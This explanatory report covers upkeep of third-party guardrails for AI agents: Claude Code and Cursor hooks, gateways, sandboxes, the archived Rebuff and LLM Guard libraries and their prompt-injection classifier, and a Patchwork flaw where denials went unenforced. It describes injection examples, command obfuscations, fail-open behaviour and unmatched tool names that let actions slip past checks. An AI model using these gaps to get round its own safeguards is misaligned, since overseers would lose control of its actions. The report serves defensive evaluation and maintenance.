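# Keeping third-party safety tools for AI agents working as platforms change

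## What third-party guardrails for AI agents are and why they need upkeep

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It receives a task, proposes an action, gets the result and proposes the next action. The model only produces text, and a separate program, the agent platform, acts on that text by opening files, running commands and contacting other services. Each request from the model to the platform is called a tool call. Agent platforms include OpenClaw and two made for programmers, Anthropic's Claude Code and its competitor Cursor.

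A guardrail is software outside the model that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Many guardrails are built by third parties, who make neither the model nor the platform. These guardrails need upkeep mostly because they rely on interfaces that someone else controls.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the model proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and its contents without asking for confirmation. The tool call contains the name of the tool, `Bash`, which is the shell that will run the command, and the text of the command. Outside code can intervene at four places before the directory is deleted.

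### Four places to check a command

A developer who builds an agent can call a checking library from the application's own code. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one that returns a verdict on every proposed action: allow, warn, block or review. The library first undoes common disguises, so that `r=rm; $r -rf /` becomes `rm -rf /`, an attempt to delete the whole disk, and then checks the result against 170 rules. A library can inspect only what the application gives it, which can include earlier steps of the session. Yang notes that the software running the agent must intercept each tool call and present it as a record with fixed fields before the call executes. Other libraries handle only text. LLM Guard, which its owner has since archived, scans a model's inputs and outputs. According to *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, an evaluation on Mozilla.ai's blog, developers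 trained most guardrail models for those inputs and outputs. The evaluation also tested two general-purpose judge models on tool calls, and neither scored above about 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines missed faults with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

The programmer in the example cannot add a library call to Claude Code, because the application belongs to Anthropic. Anthropic instead offers a hook, a point at which the platform calls outside code. Anthropic's hooks reference shows how a hook handles the example's `rm -rf` command. Just before the tool runs, the platform checks whether the tool's name fits the hook's matcher, here `Bash`, and whether the command meets an optional condition, here that it starts with `rm`. If both fit, the platform starts the programmer's script and passes it the tool's name, the command, the working directory and a few other fields. The script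 finds `rm -rf` and prints the decision "deny", and Claude Code cancels the call and gives the model the reason. If either check fails, the script never starts and the command proceeds without this check. The hook therefore depends on the name of the event that triggers it, the name of the tool, the layout of the input and the exact wording of the reply.

A gateway is a server on the network path. Anthropic describes the kind that sits between Claude Code and the model provider, which companies use to log traffic, control costs and manage access keys. The model's reply, including the `rm` command, passes through this gateway, so the gateway could block the command. To do so, it has to handle the provider's request format, each request's headers and the order in which pieces of a reply arrive. Other gateways sit between the platform and tool servers, which are separate programs that offer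 tools to agents. These gateways never receive `rm -rf /tmp/build`, because Claude Code runs its shell tool itself.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines how much this placement matters. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which of them a check in each position would cover. A basic gateway in front of tool servers covers one. The platform's own permission checks cover five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13.

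The command reaches the operating system last, and a sandbox can block the deletion there. By default, the sandbox that Anthropic ships with Claude Code lets shell commands and any processes they start write only to the working directory and its subdirectories. If the project is elsewhere, `rm -rf /tmp/build` fails, even if the command is disguised. The sandbox relies on operating system facilities, Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. It has no information about a command's purpose, so the same command succeeds when aimed at the project's own source code. Yang points out that an agent sending a customer database over a permitted connection is also operating within its sandbox. Working at the kernel level also doesn't guarantee that a guardrail checks every action. When Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane, a kernel-level guardrail, on 15 test actions, it checked seven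 and missed eight because it monitored only some of the relevant system events.

### When the check itself breaks

Each of these checks is a program that can crash, time out or be missing. A guardrail fails open if the action proceeds when the check breaks, and fails closed if the failure blocks the action.

Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open, meaning that a command normally runs if the hook script meant to check it crashes, times out or has a mistyped file path. The script blocks the command if it ends with exit code 2, and does not block it if it ends with exit code 0 and prints nothing. Anthropic warns that the command also normally runs after exit code 1, the Unix convention for failure. Since version 2.1.295, developers can make a hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. Cursor documents the same fail-open default for its own hooks. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also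 runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, unless an administrator has set Claude Code to exit instead.

cdot65's *Design Decisions*, notes on a third-party hook that sends prompts and responses to a remote scanning service, makes a reasonable argument for this choice, which is that an outage of the service must not stop developers from working. Yang made the opposite choice for AgentTrust. Any internal error produces the verdict "review", which holds the action for a person or a second policy, and 13 automated tests check this behaviour. Failing open is tolerable where somebody reads the error notices, but when an agent works unattended overnight, nobody reads them until morning.

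Failing closed also has a limit, because it applies only when the platform tries to run the check and the attempt fails. If the platform never calls the check, the setting has no effect.

### How a guardrail goes stale

A guardrail is stale when people still have it installed and trust it, but it no longer matches the current platform, models or attacks. A guardrail can become stale in four ways.

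The platform's interface can change. On Windows machines without Git Bash (a Windows port of the Bash shell), Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool named `PowerShell` and does not register `Bash`. Anthropic warns that a hook with the matcher `Bash` never fires on these machines and that `onFailure` does not help. The list of tools also changes. In October 2025, Anthropic gave `Task` as the name to match for subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. By November 2026, the list had `Agent` instead, and it included new tools such as `PowerShell` and `Workflow`. Gateways need similar upkeep. LiteLLM, a third-party gateway, keeps a file of the experimental headers that each model provider accepts, and somebody must add new ones as they appear. Anthropic advises operators whose gateways forward traffic to an Anthropic-format service to let unknown headers and fields through,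 because a gateway with a fixed list breaks each new feature on the day of its release.

Attacks change as well, and so do the things a guardrail has to recognise. A scanner that finds leaked access keys by their prefix and length will miss new keys if the issuer changes the format. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail model that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records and deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, monitoring of live traffic found threats the model had missed, and the researchers selected six to study. Three were new disguises, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols. The other three were kinds of harmful content that the training had not covered, such as help with gambling. These cases show that gaps appeared within three months, but because they were selected, they can't be used to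 calculate how quickly the guardrail became less effective.

The third cause is a change in the model, because a guardrail has to catch whatever the model lets through. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that providers can update a hosted model unannounced, without changing the address customers use to reach it, and that they rarely disclose which behaviours got worse. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, an article for the testing company Promptfoo, Zang describes a customer whose agent's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% after it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. Zang attributes the drop to the newer model following instructions more literally, including those that an attacker had hidden in documents.

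That is one customer of a company that sells such tests, and both models are old by now. Later comparisons show the same irregularity. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of cases against 8.0% for GPT-5.2, even though its text was safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, the newer model did better, with injected instructions taking over GPT-5 in 26.3% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often. A version number therefore predicts very little about safety. An update may also raise a model's overall accuracy and still make it worse on individual cases, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single measure that identifies those cases.

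The guardrail that worked best for an old model may also be the wrong choice for its replacement. *RAIL Guard* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely least often, in 2.4% of cases, when the guardrail checked only its text. With a seemingly stricter check before each action, the rate was 6.8%.

Some detectors depend on the model more directly because they read its internal activations instead of its text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set such detectors to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a successor without adjusting the detectors. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The detectors still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so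 a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, simply resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target, but someone has to know that the model has changed and reset the threshold.

Finally, a guardrail's own dependencies change. Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, introduced a default security policy that prevents bubblewrap from isolating processes, and Anthropic tells users to add an exception by hand. A user who upgrades Ubuntu, skips that step and keeps the fail-open default may get a warning but no sandbox. Toyoda and colleagues had a similar problem with ActPlane, which failed to load on two of the three Linux kernels they tried.

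### Whether a stale guardrail is worse than none

An outdated check may be worse than no check, because people give an agent more freedom when they believe something is checking it. Platforms also give agents more freedom when a safeguard is in place. Anthropic says its sandbox's auto-allow mode runs shell commands without asking the user if they can run inside the sandbox, even where a file edit would normally need approval.

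Suppose a programmer who approves each command by hand stops half of the harmful ones and lets the agent run 100 commands a day. After installing a guardrail, the programmer stops approving commands, and the agent runs 300 a day. If the same proportion of commands is harmful, the guardrail must catch five in six of the harmful ones to let through no more harm than before. In general, the harm that gets through is proportional to N(1 − c), where N is the number of commands and c is the share of harmful ones that the programmer or guardrail catches. Installing a guardrail raises N at once. As the guardrail goes out of date, c falls, and the user has no particular reason to notice.

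Whether a guardrail improves on a programmer's review depends largely on how good the programmer is at catching harmful actions. Anthropic justifies the sandbox partly by approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. If so, programmers catch few harmful actions, and even a mediocre guardrail catches more. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an external guardrail raised the safety scores of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

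So the claim that a stale guardrail can be worse than none is a hypothesis. The documentation shows that users rely on checks in place of approvals, but not how much harm follows when a check degrades. Evidence on that has to come from actual cases, such as the hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw that stopped blocking without any visible error, and the older software that people kept using after its maintainers left.

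### Finished and abandoned software

An old guardrail is not necessarily stale. Some programs do one fixed job, and once they do it correctly, they are finished and need no further releases. Software is abandoned when nobody maintains it any longer, whether or not anyone has said so. Finished and abandoned software look the same from the outside because releases stop in both cases.

A fixed rule on file paths may not need updating, but the code that connects it to the platform still needs a maintainer. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a script that blocks edits to `.env` (a file that often holds passwords), `package-lock.json` and anything in the `.git` directory. New forms of prompt injection don't make that list out of date. However, on Windows, Claude Code passes file paths with backslashes, so a rule that looks for `/src/` never matches and the edit goes through. The script also covers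 only the two editing tools, so the model can still change the same files with a shell command.

A detector of new attacks is never finished, because other people keep changing what it has to detect. Even a change of format can defeat it. In tests reported on Mozilla.ai's blog, a detector named Sentinel had an F1 score of 0.87 for malicious instructions hidden in emails but only 0.03 for instructions hidden in tables. AgentTrust's task is partly stable, since what `rm` does has barely changed in decades, but people keep finding new ways to hide the command. Yang reports that AgentTrust was 96.7% accurate on 630 further scenarios with a patched set of rules, but cautions that this did not test it on unseen cases.

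A user cannot tell from the date of the last release which sort of old guardrail is installed. A live denial test can partly answer this. The user tries a harmless action that the guardrail must block, through the real platform, and checks whether it is blocked. For the path rule, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to add a comment to `.env`. Toyoda and colleagues used a similar test before every measurement, starting each run only after the guardrail had refused one forbidden action. The test catches a broken connection to the platform within a minute, but it cannot show whether a detector is out of date. Keeping a detector current requires someone to keep collecting new attacks.

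## LLM Guard and Rebuff: two archived guardrail libraries

The security company Protect AI used to collect attacks for two open-source libraries, Rebuff and LLM Guard, which screen the text that goes into and comes out of a language model. It archived Rebuff in May 2025 and LLM Guard in July 2026, so both repositories are now read-only and can't receive fixes. Both libraries still install and run, and other products still contain LLM Guard's prompt injection detector, a small classifier that Protect AI last changed in spring 2024.

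### Three acquisitions in two years

Rebuff began as an independent project. In *Rebuff*, a guest post on the blog of LangChain (a framework for building applications on language models), Pienaar and Anver presented it as alpha software and declined to make guarantees for production use. According to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023), Protect AI acquired the project in July 2023 and continued to develop it. Cankurt's *Rebuff*, an entry in a catalogue of security tools, reports that the last release came out in January 2024 and that Protect AI archived the repository on 16 May 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last code change to 7 August 2024. Its mid-May 2025 record lists the repository as still open, with 33 unresolved issues, which fits Cankurt's date.

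LLM Guard came from Laiyer AI, a startup whose team signed an early release of *LLM Guard*. Protect AI bought the startup in January 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Protect AI*. Safety CLI's *llm-guard* dates version 0.3.15 to 22 August 2024, and pepy.tech's *llm-guard* dates the last version, 0.3.16, to 19 May 2025. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, had already agreed to buy Protect AI on 28 April 2025. AppSec Santa's *Protect AI Guardian* reports that it completed the purchase in July.

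According to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a migration guide by Grepture, which sells a replacement, the exact date LLM Guard's repository became read-only was 9 July 2026. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* confirms the archiving and reports Protect AI's notice, which covers both the library and the models the company published for it on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Protect AI no longer develops or maintains any of them.

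Grepture attributes the slowdown to the sale, but the dates only partly support this. LLM Guard had already gone eight months without a release when Palo Alto Networks announced the deal, and its prompt-injection classifier had not changed for about a year. Palo Alto Networks launched a commercial product for screening AI traffic in the month of the archiving, but its *Announcing General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) credits technology from Portkey, another company it had just bought. A new owner with paid products has little reason to maintain a free competitor, but nothing published shows that this was the reason.

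Work on both libraries stopped long before the official notice. Rebuff was archived about sixteen months after its last release, and LLM Guard nearly fourteen months after its last release. Anyone who moved from Rebuff to LLM Guard when Protect AI archived Rebuff had to move again a little over a year later.

### How Rebuff and LLM Guard check text

In Pienaar and Anver's example for Rebuff, an application turns users' questions into database queries, and a user types an instruction to ignore earlier requests and delete a table. Rebuff first compares the input with patterns typical of attacks and gives it a score of 0.75. It then asks a separate language model whether the input looks like an attack, which returns 1.0, the maximum. Finally, Rebuff converts the input to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close it is to stored embeddings of earlier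 attacks. The developer sets a threshold for each score, and the application can block the input if any score exceeds its threshold.

Rebuff's fourth layer checks the model's output. Before each request, Rebuff adds a random string, known as a canary word, to the application's own instructions. The model has no legitimate reason to repeat this string, so if it appears in the output, someone has probably extracted the instructions. Rebuff then stores the embedding of the offending input so that it can recognise similar ones. Pienaar and Anver call the library "self-hardening" for this reason. This makes up slightly for the lack of a maintainer, since each installation can add to its own list of attacks. However, the canary word only reveals attacks that leak the prompt, so the list doesn't grow when an attack does other damage.

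LLM Guard has more parts than Rebuff, and each is simpler. A developer chooses from 15 input scanners and 20 output scanners, then runs the text through the chosen ones in order. Each scanner returns the text, sometimes altered, with a pass or fail and a risk score. The application's own code determines what happens after a failed check. For example, the Anonymize scanner replaces a customer's name and card number with placeholders before the prompt leaves the company, and Deanonymize puts the real values back into the reply.

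The parts of these libraries age at different rates. LLM Guard's TokenLimit scanner measures the length of an input, BanSubstrings searches for words the developer has listed, and the JSON scanner checks whether an output is valid JSON. These scanners don't need updates. The Secrets scanner does, because it will miss every new format of access key, as Grepture points out. The scanners for prompt injection, toxic language and personal data rely on trained models that Protect AI will not retrain. Rebuff's attack patterns and stored examples will not be updated either. Rebuff's second layer also depends on an outside service. According to PyPI's *Rebuff.ai*, it sends its question to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo unless the developer names another model. If OpenAI withdraws that model, the default stops working.

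Dependencies age as well. LLM Guard relies on several large packages for running models, and its final release installs only on Python 3.10 to 3.12, so a company that moves to Python 3.13 has to drop the library or patch it. Two of the packages it builds on have since needed security fixes, one for CVE-2026-26007 and the other for a critical flaw in `transformers`. Failed installations and alerts from vulnerability scanners make these problems visible, but a classifier that misses a new attack causes no error. Safety CLI lists no known flaws for LLM Guard 0.3.15, but it tracks flaws in the code of Python packages, not attacks that a classifier misses.

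### The classifier inside LLM Guard

LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner runs a model named deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2. Protect AI made it by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-base, a small Microsoft language model, to classify text as either harmless or an injection.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 public datasets as training material, along with attacks that the company's staff wrote after reading research papers, articles, security competition entries and feedback from LLM Guard's users. That feedback shows how a maintained project can help a detector, since users had somewhere to report the attacks it missed. The detector covers only English and does not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Protect AI also advises against running it on system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model, because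 it raises false alarms on them.

In January 2025, the file history of Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* had 11 entries. The model was nine months old, and the newest entry, a licence file, was eight months old. The history still had 11 entries in March 2026. The version of LLM Guard released in May 2025 therefore relied on a detector that was already a year old, and Protect AI did not change that detector for more than two years before the archiving. Users apparently did not mind, as the number of people who had marked the model as a favourite on Hugging Face rose from 33 to 81 between January 2025 and March 2026.

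Protect AI tested the classifier on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. The classifier caught 99.74% of the attacks (its recall), 91.59% of its alerts were correct (its precision), and its accuracy was 95.25%. Together, these figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that the classifier flagged about 9% of the harmless ones, a rate the card leaves out.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

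Results from later tests varied widely. The earliest, *Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (2025), compared a Protect AI classifier with a new detector on three public datasets. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built a set of 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for example because they discuss security or are phrased as commands. They also reformatted some of these prompts, such as by wrapping them in JSON, the format many tools use to return results to an agent. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested the classifier on documents that an application retrieves and passes to a model.

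Two more sets of results come from people who publish their own detectors. The hlyn-labs model card, *Prompt Injection Detector*, gives scores on a public set of 5,000 prompts from the company Qualifire. *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, by astoreyai, gives results on 116 prompts from a dataset by the company deepset.

| Test | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, own test | 99.7% | about 9%* |
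| *Detection Method for Prompt Injection*, three datasets | 93.5%, 86.4%, 75.3% | about 0.6%, 1%, 3.5%* |
| Shire and Kim | 85.8% | 21.6% of attack-like text, 45.3% after reformatting |
| *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| *Prompt Injection Detector* | 65.7% | about 23%* |
| astoreyai | 36.7% | none |

*Calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

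The false alarm rates are hard to compare because Shire and Kim chose text likely to trigger false alarms, and they warn that their figures do not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. Still, agents read a lot of such text, including documentation, security advisories and JSON.

When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alerts false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 80 of the 100 attacks and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs, so only about 7% of its 1,079 alerts are real. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, r the recall and f the rate of false alarms, the share of alerts that are real is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). Because p is tiny, this share depends mainly on f. In the example, catching all 100 attacks would raise it only to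 about 9%.

These numbers are realistic for the frozen classifier. In *Jataayu · Prompt-Injection Detector · v0.1*, another competing model, srallaba set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless text. It caught 78.7% of attacks on average across six datasets. The default threshold is less favourable, because at the rates from the test on retrieved documents, 88.8% and 7.0%, only about one alert in 80 would be real. Protect AI reported a precision of 91.59% from a test in which half of the inputs were attacks, and that figure would fall to about 1%.

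Even people who build detectors can confuse precision with the false alarm rate. hlyn-labs writes that Protect AI's classifier blocks one in three legitimate users, citing its precision of 65%. That precision means that one in three alerts is false. The classifier blocked about 23% of harmless prompts, which is still high. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that detectors should be compared only at very low false alarm rates, and that probably no model provider would accept a rate of 3%.

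A team that gets a hundred alerts a day, of which one or two are real attacks, will probably keep the library installed but stop reading the alerts or raise the threshold. If the detector blocks automatically, users complain and somebody turns it off without uninstalling the library.

### Ageing or weak from the start

The drop from 99.7% in 2024 to between 37% and 94% in later tests is weak evidence of decay, because each test used different prompts and some of the weaknesses were clearly there when Protect AI released the model.

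False alarms are the clearest case, because Protect AI's own figures already implied a rate of about 9% in 2024 and harmless text hasn't changed much since. srallaba ran the classifier on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", and it flagged a quarter of them. If those words triggered the false alarms, they would have done so when the model was released.

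The classifier also missed attacks that predate it, catching 36.7% of the deepset prompts. *Detection Method for Prompt Injection* reports that a Protect AI classifier caught 75.3% of a different selection from deepset, so the choice of prompts within one dataset can double the score.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested LLM Guard's scanner on four sets of prompts and got both very good and very bad results from the same unchanged model. On 3,986 prompts from Qualifire's set, it separated attacks from harmless text better than the other detectors in their comparison. On a set combining 339 injection attacks with NotInject's harmless prompts, it caught none of the attacks when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, and one when it allowed 5%. It was also weak on the other two sets, but many of the attacks in these are plain requests for harmful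 content, which Protect AI did not intend the model to detect. The tests ran in the same month, so the model's age cannot explain the differences between their results.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (November 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that detectors simply get worse with age. Protect AI's classifier was then two and a half years old, and it was still the most accurate detector in the comparison, at 93.6%. It caught all 300 attacks disguised by obfuscation but only 78.9% of indirect injections, which reach the model through outside content and matter most for agents. Protect AI's previous version scored 78.9% overall on the same test, so the last update seems to have improved accuracy by almost 15 points. Protect AI's own test had shown a gain of less than half a point.

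Detectors do age, though. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured this for jailbreaks, using prompts collected over ten months. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, a detector that received no updates caught 99.8% of attacks at first and 94.5% later. The share of attacks it missed therefore rose more than 25-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%, even though the drift was gradual and the study covered only simple, single-message attacks. Regular retraining prevented most of the loss, even when the detector labeled its own new training data.

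The same kind of test would show whether the Protect AI classifier has aged or was weak from the start. A researcher would run the frozen model, at one fixed threshold, on attacks collected before spring 2024 and on attacks collected afterwards. Catching 90% of the older attacks but 70% of the newer ones would indicate aging, while catching 70% of both would indicate that the classifier was always weak.

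The two sets in this test should contain the same kinds of attack, since a higher share of indirect injections in the newer set would lower the score even if the classifier had not become outdated. Attacks should be dated by when someone first used or wrote them, because a benchmark from 2026 may consist largely of prompts from 2023. The older attacks must also be absent from the classifier's training data, or its earlier performance will look better than it was. Such overlap is common; srallaba found that the training data of an earlier Jataayu build overlapped its test data by 41.8%, and the clean replacement caught 82.8% of attacks where the earlier build had caught 85.3%. Newer attacks may also be harder to detect. The researcher could check this by running a second detector, trained on attacks from both periods, to see whether its score falls as well.

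The published tests of the classifier group attacks by type or source, not by date, so the effect of two years without updates will remain unknown until someone compares its results on older and newer attacks. For now, it is fair to conclude that the classifier had serious faults in 2024 and that it still works well on conventional attacks in English.

### Where the archived tools remain in use

Archiving a project changes its GitHub page, but most users never visit that page. They install from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, or follow a guide that someone else wrote. In May 2026, a year after Protect AI archived Rebuff, LangChain's documentation still presented it as protection against prompt injection, without a warning. The sample code was also for an outdated version. It used a class named `Rebuff` and sent each input to a hosted Rebuff service, while the final release documents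 a different class, `RebuffSdk`, which works with the developer's own OpenAI and Pinecone accounts.

In December 2026, Rebuff was still available on PyPI, with a warning that it is a prototype but no notice that Protect AI had archived it. In May 2026, a year after the last release of Protect AI's LLM Guard, its package page contained a statement that the developers were "constantly improving" the repository.

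In June 2026, a few weeks before LLM Guard was archived, pepy.tech counted 269,747 downloads of it in 30 days and almost three million in total. These figures include automated traffic, such as build servers that reinstall the same package many times a day, so the number of actual users is much smaller. Over the preceding quarter, only 61% of downloads were of the final version. About 20% were of version 0.3.15, which was by then almost two years old, and the rest were of other versions, most of them even older.

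The classifier has spread further than the library. HikmaAI offers a compressed copy for security gateways and says it did not retrain the model. PIsberg's *llm-fw* describes a program that screens traffic to language models on a user's own machine and offers the classifier as an optional stage. PIsberg reports that adding it roughly doubles the share of attacks caught, compared with the program's faster checks alone. The classifier also raised false alarms on text that only quotes or translates an attack, so PIsberg added a check that turns such a block into a warning. This is a sensible repair of a kind the original no longer gets. But users of either product depend on a 2024 model that its makers no longer maintain, and they may not learn this unless they look up where it came from.

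Newer detectors have not displaced the Protect AI classifier. Hugging Face has listed 19,850 monthly downloads for it, compared with 152 for Jataayu and 39 for the hlyn-labs model, although the counts are from different months.

### Replace, fork or move to a gateway

Before choosing, a team should list the scanners it runs. Grepture estimates that most teams use about four, for personal data, secrets, prompt injection and sometimes toxic language. A team that only limits input length and bans certain words can keep the old code for as long as it still installs, or rewrite it in an afternoon.

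For the rest, the obvious choice is a maintained library. Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA develops, and Guardrails AI, and names Lakera Guard as a commercial option. For personal data, Grepture suggests Microsoft's Presidio, but warns that it does not look for secrets, so a team would have to replace one tool with several, each with its own updates. Check Point bought Lakera in September 2025, which does not guarantee the product's future. Lakera's customers are in roughly the position Protect AI's were in a few months earlier, except that they pay and can ask for a contract.

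A maintained detector is also not necessarily better. On retrieved documents, Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% of attacks, slightly more than the frozen classifier, but flagged 69.0% of harmless texts. Its successor, PromptGuard 2, caught 36.9% of attacks in Shire and Kim's test. The hlyn-labs model and Jataayu both beat the Protect AI classifier, but in their own developers' tests. A team that switches should compare candidates on a sample of its own traffic, with particular attention to false alarms.

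LLM Guard's licence allows anyone to copy and change the code, so someone can also continue the project as a fork, under a new name. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes a fork, `llm-guardrails-maintained`, that existed before Protect AI archived the original. Version 0.3.18 includes fixes for both security flaws in dependencies and for several bugs, one of them in the setup of the prompt-injection scanner. It also supports Python 3.13 and 3.14 and has a new scanner with more than ten patterns for threats to agents. The fork solves the problem of ageing dependencies, and a team that needs time to migrate could reasonably use it. But its list of changes does not mention a retrained classifier, so its prompt-injection scanner probably catches the same attacks as the original.

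Updating the classifier is the expensive part of maintaining a private fork, because training it on one kind of attack may not help it catch others. astoreyai raised the classifier's recall on the deepset prompts from 36.7% to 81.7%, but did so by training it further on other prompts from the same dataset. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, a newly trained classifier caught every indirect injection, a type included in its training data, but only 18.2% of obfuscated attacks, which were not included. Shire and Kim found a similar limit for false alarms. Training detectors on harmless prompts written to resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts of that sort, but most of those on similar text from public sources remained. Somebody therefore has to keep gathering attacks and harmless text from many sources, and few teams that chose a free library will want to pay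 for that. Grepture seems right that an unmaintained fork is no better than the archived original.

Grepture recommends a gateway between the application and the model provider. Its best argument is that a library checks text only where a developer remembered to call it, and developers can forget to do so each time they add a feature or agent. With a gateway, the developer changes the address where the application sends its requests, and the gateway's operator handles updates. This suits companies with many applications in different programming languages.

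But Grepture sells such a gateway, and it overstates the coverage by implying that nothing leaves unscanned. A request passes through the gateway only if the program sending it uses the gateway's address. PIsberg explains that many programs, including Claude Code, ignore the usual proxy setting, so `llm-fw` has to redirect their traffic at the operating-system level. Even that does not work for providers that give each customer a separate address, such as Microsoft's Azure. Grepture concedes that gateways usually lack LLM Guard's less common scanners, such as those for bias or output format.

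The detector inside a gateway also needs upkeep. HikmaAI's copy of the classifier is meant for gateways, and `llm-fw` can also run it. A company could replace LLM Guard with a new, actively developed product and still be scanning its traffic with the same 2024 detector. Buyers should ask which detector a gateway runs, when its maker last trained it, and on what data.

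## Hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw: guardrails that failed silently

LLM Guard's classifier fails by misclassifying text, but a hook can make the right decision and still fail if the agent platform doesn't receive that decision in a form it acts on. From February to April 2026, a tool named Patchwork logged actions as denied while Claude Code carried them out. Cursor and OpenClaw users have had related faults, often with no visible error.

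### The exchange between platform and guardrail

For each tool call, the platform sends the hook a JSON object describing the call. The hook responds with an exit code (the number every program returns when it ends), a JSON object, or both, and the platform runs or cancels the call accordingly.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines the answers that Claude Code accepts. Instead of using exit code 2, a guardrail can end with exit code 0 and print an object with a section named `hookSpecificOutput`, which holds the name of the event, `PreToolUse`, and a `permissionDecision`. The decision "deny" cancels the call, "ask" asks the user to confirm it, and "allow" skips the usual permission prompt. If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence. By default, most other outcomes leave the call unblocked:

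| What the hook does | Result for the tool call |
|---|---|
| Exit code 2, with any output | Blocked |
| Exit code 0, valid JSON with "deny" | Blocked |
| Exit code 0, plain text or no output | Not blocked |
| Exit code 0, invalid JSON | Not blocked, error notice |
| Any other exit code, valid JSON with "deny" | Blocked |
| Any other exit code, no valid JSON | Not blocked, error notice |
| No answer within the time limit, normally ten minutes | Not blocked |

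If the hook does not block a call, Claude Code still applies its ordinary permission rules. Users who approve commands by hand will therefore see a prompt, but users who installed the hook so they could stop approving commands will not.

Extra text in a hook's output can keep a denial from taking effect. Claude Code reads the output as JSON only if it is a single object with nothing around it. Some users' shells print a line of text whenever they start. If that line comes before the denial, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and does not block the call. Setting `onFailure` to "block" does not help, because plain text does not count as a failure.

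Cursor documents the same exit codes but different JSON. Its decision field is called `permission`, and its answer format varies by event. pivanov's *Cursor Adapter*, the documentation for a program that translates between agent platforms, lists five formats. The platforms also seem to treat an empty answer differently. Claude Code leaves the decision to its permission rules, but a user replying to ragnoroct in the Cursor forum thread *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks* reports that Cursor takes an empty object as permission to run the action.

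### Patchwork's unenforced denials

Patchwork compares an agent's actions with a policy and records the results in an audit trail. According to its *Security Advisory*, Patchwork denied an action by printing an object with `allow` set to false and an explanation in `reason`. Claude Code silently ignores fields it does not recognise, so it found no decision in the object and proceeded with the action.

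The fault affected every denial that Patchwork issued before a tool call, including those for reading password files and SSH keys, deleting directories and force-pushing to a code repository. Patchwork was also supposed to deny an action whenever it had an internal error, but it sent that denial in the same unrecognised format and so did not block the action.

On 16 April 2026, a routine review of the audit trail showed that a tool call had run even though a hook had denied it. The hook that runs before the tool logged the call as "denied" at 19:55:42, and the hook that runs afterwards logged it as "completed" at 19:55:43. Claude Code triggers the later hook only when a tool call has succeeded, so the "completed" entry meant that the action had gone ahead.

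Patchwork's developers found the cause and committed a fix the same day, which is included in version 0.6.4. They then confirmed that six kinds of forbidden action were now blocked. They rated the fault critical and told users to investigate old "denied" entries, because Claude Code had not stopped any of those actions. They did not publish the number of users or the number of actions that went ahead, so the damage is unknown.

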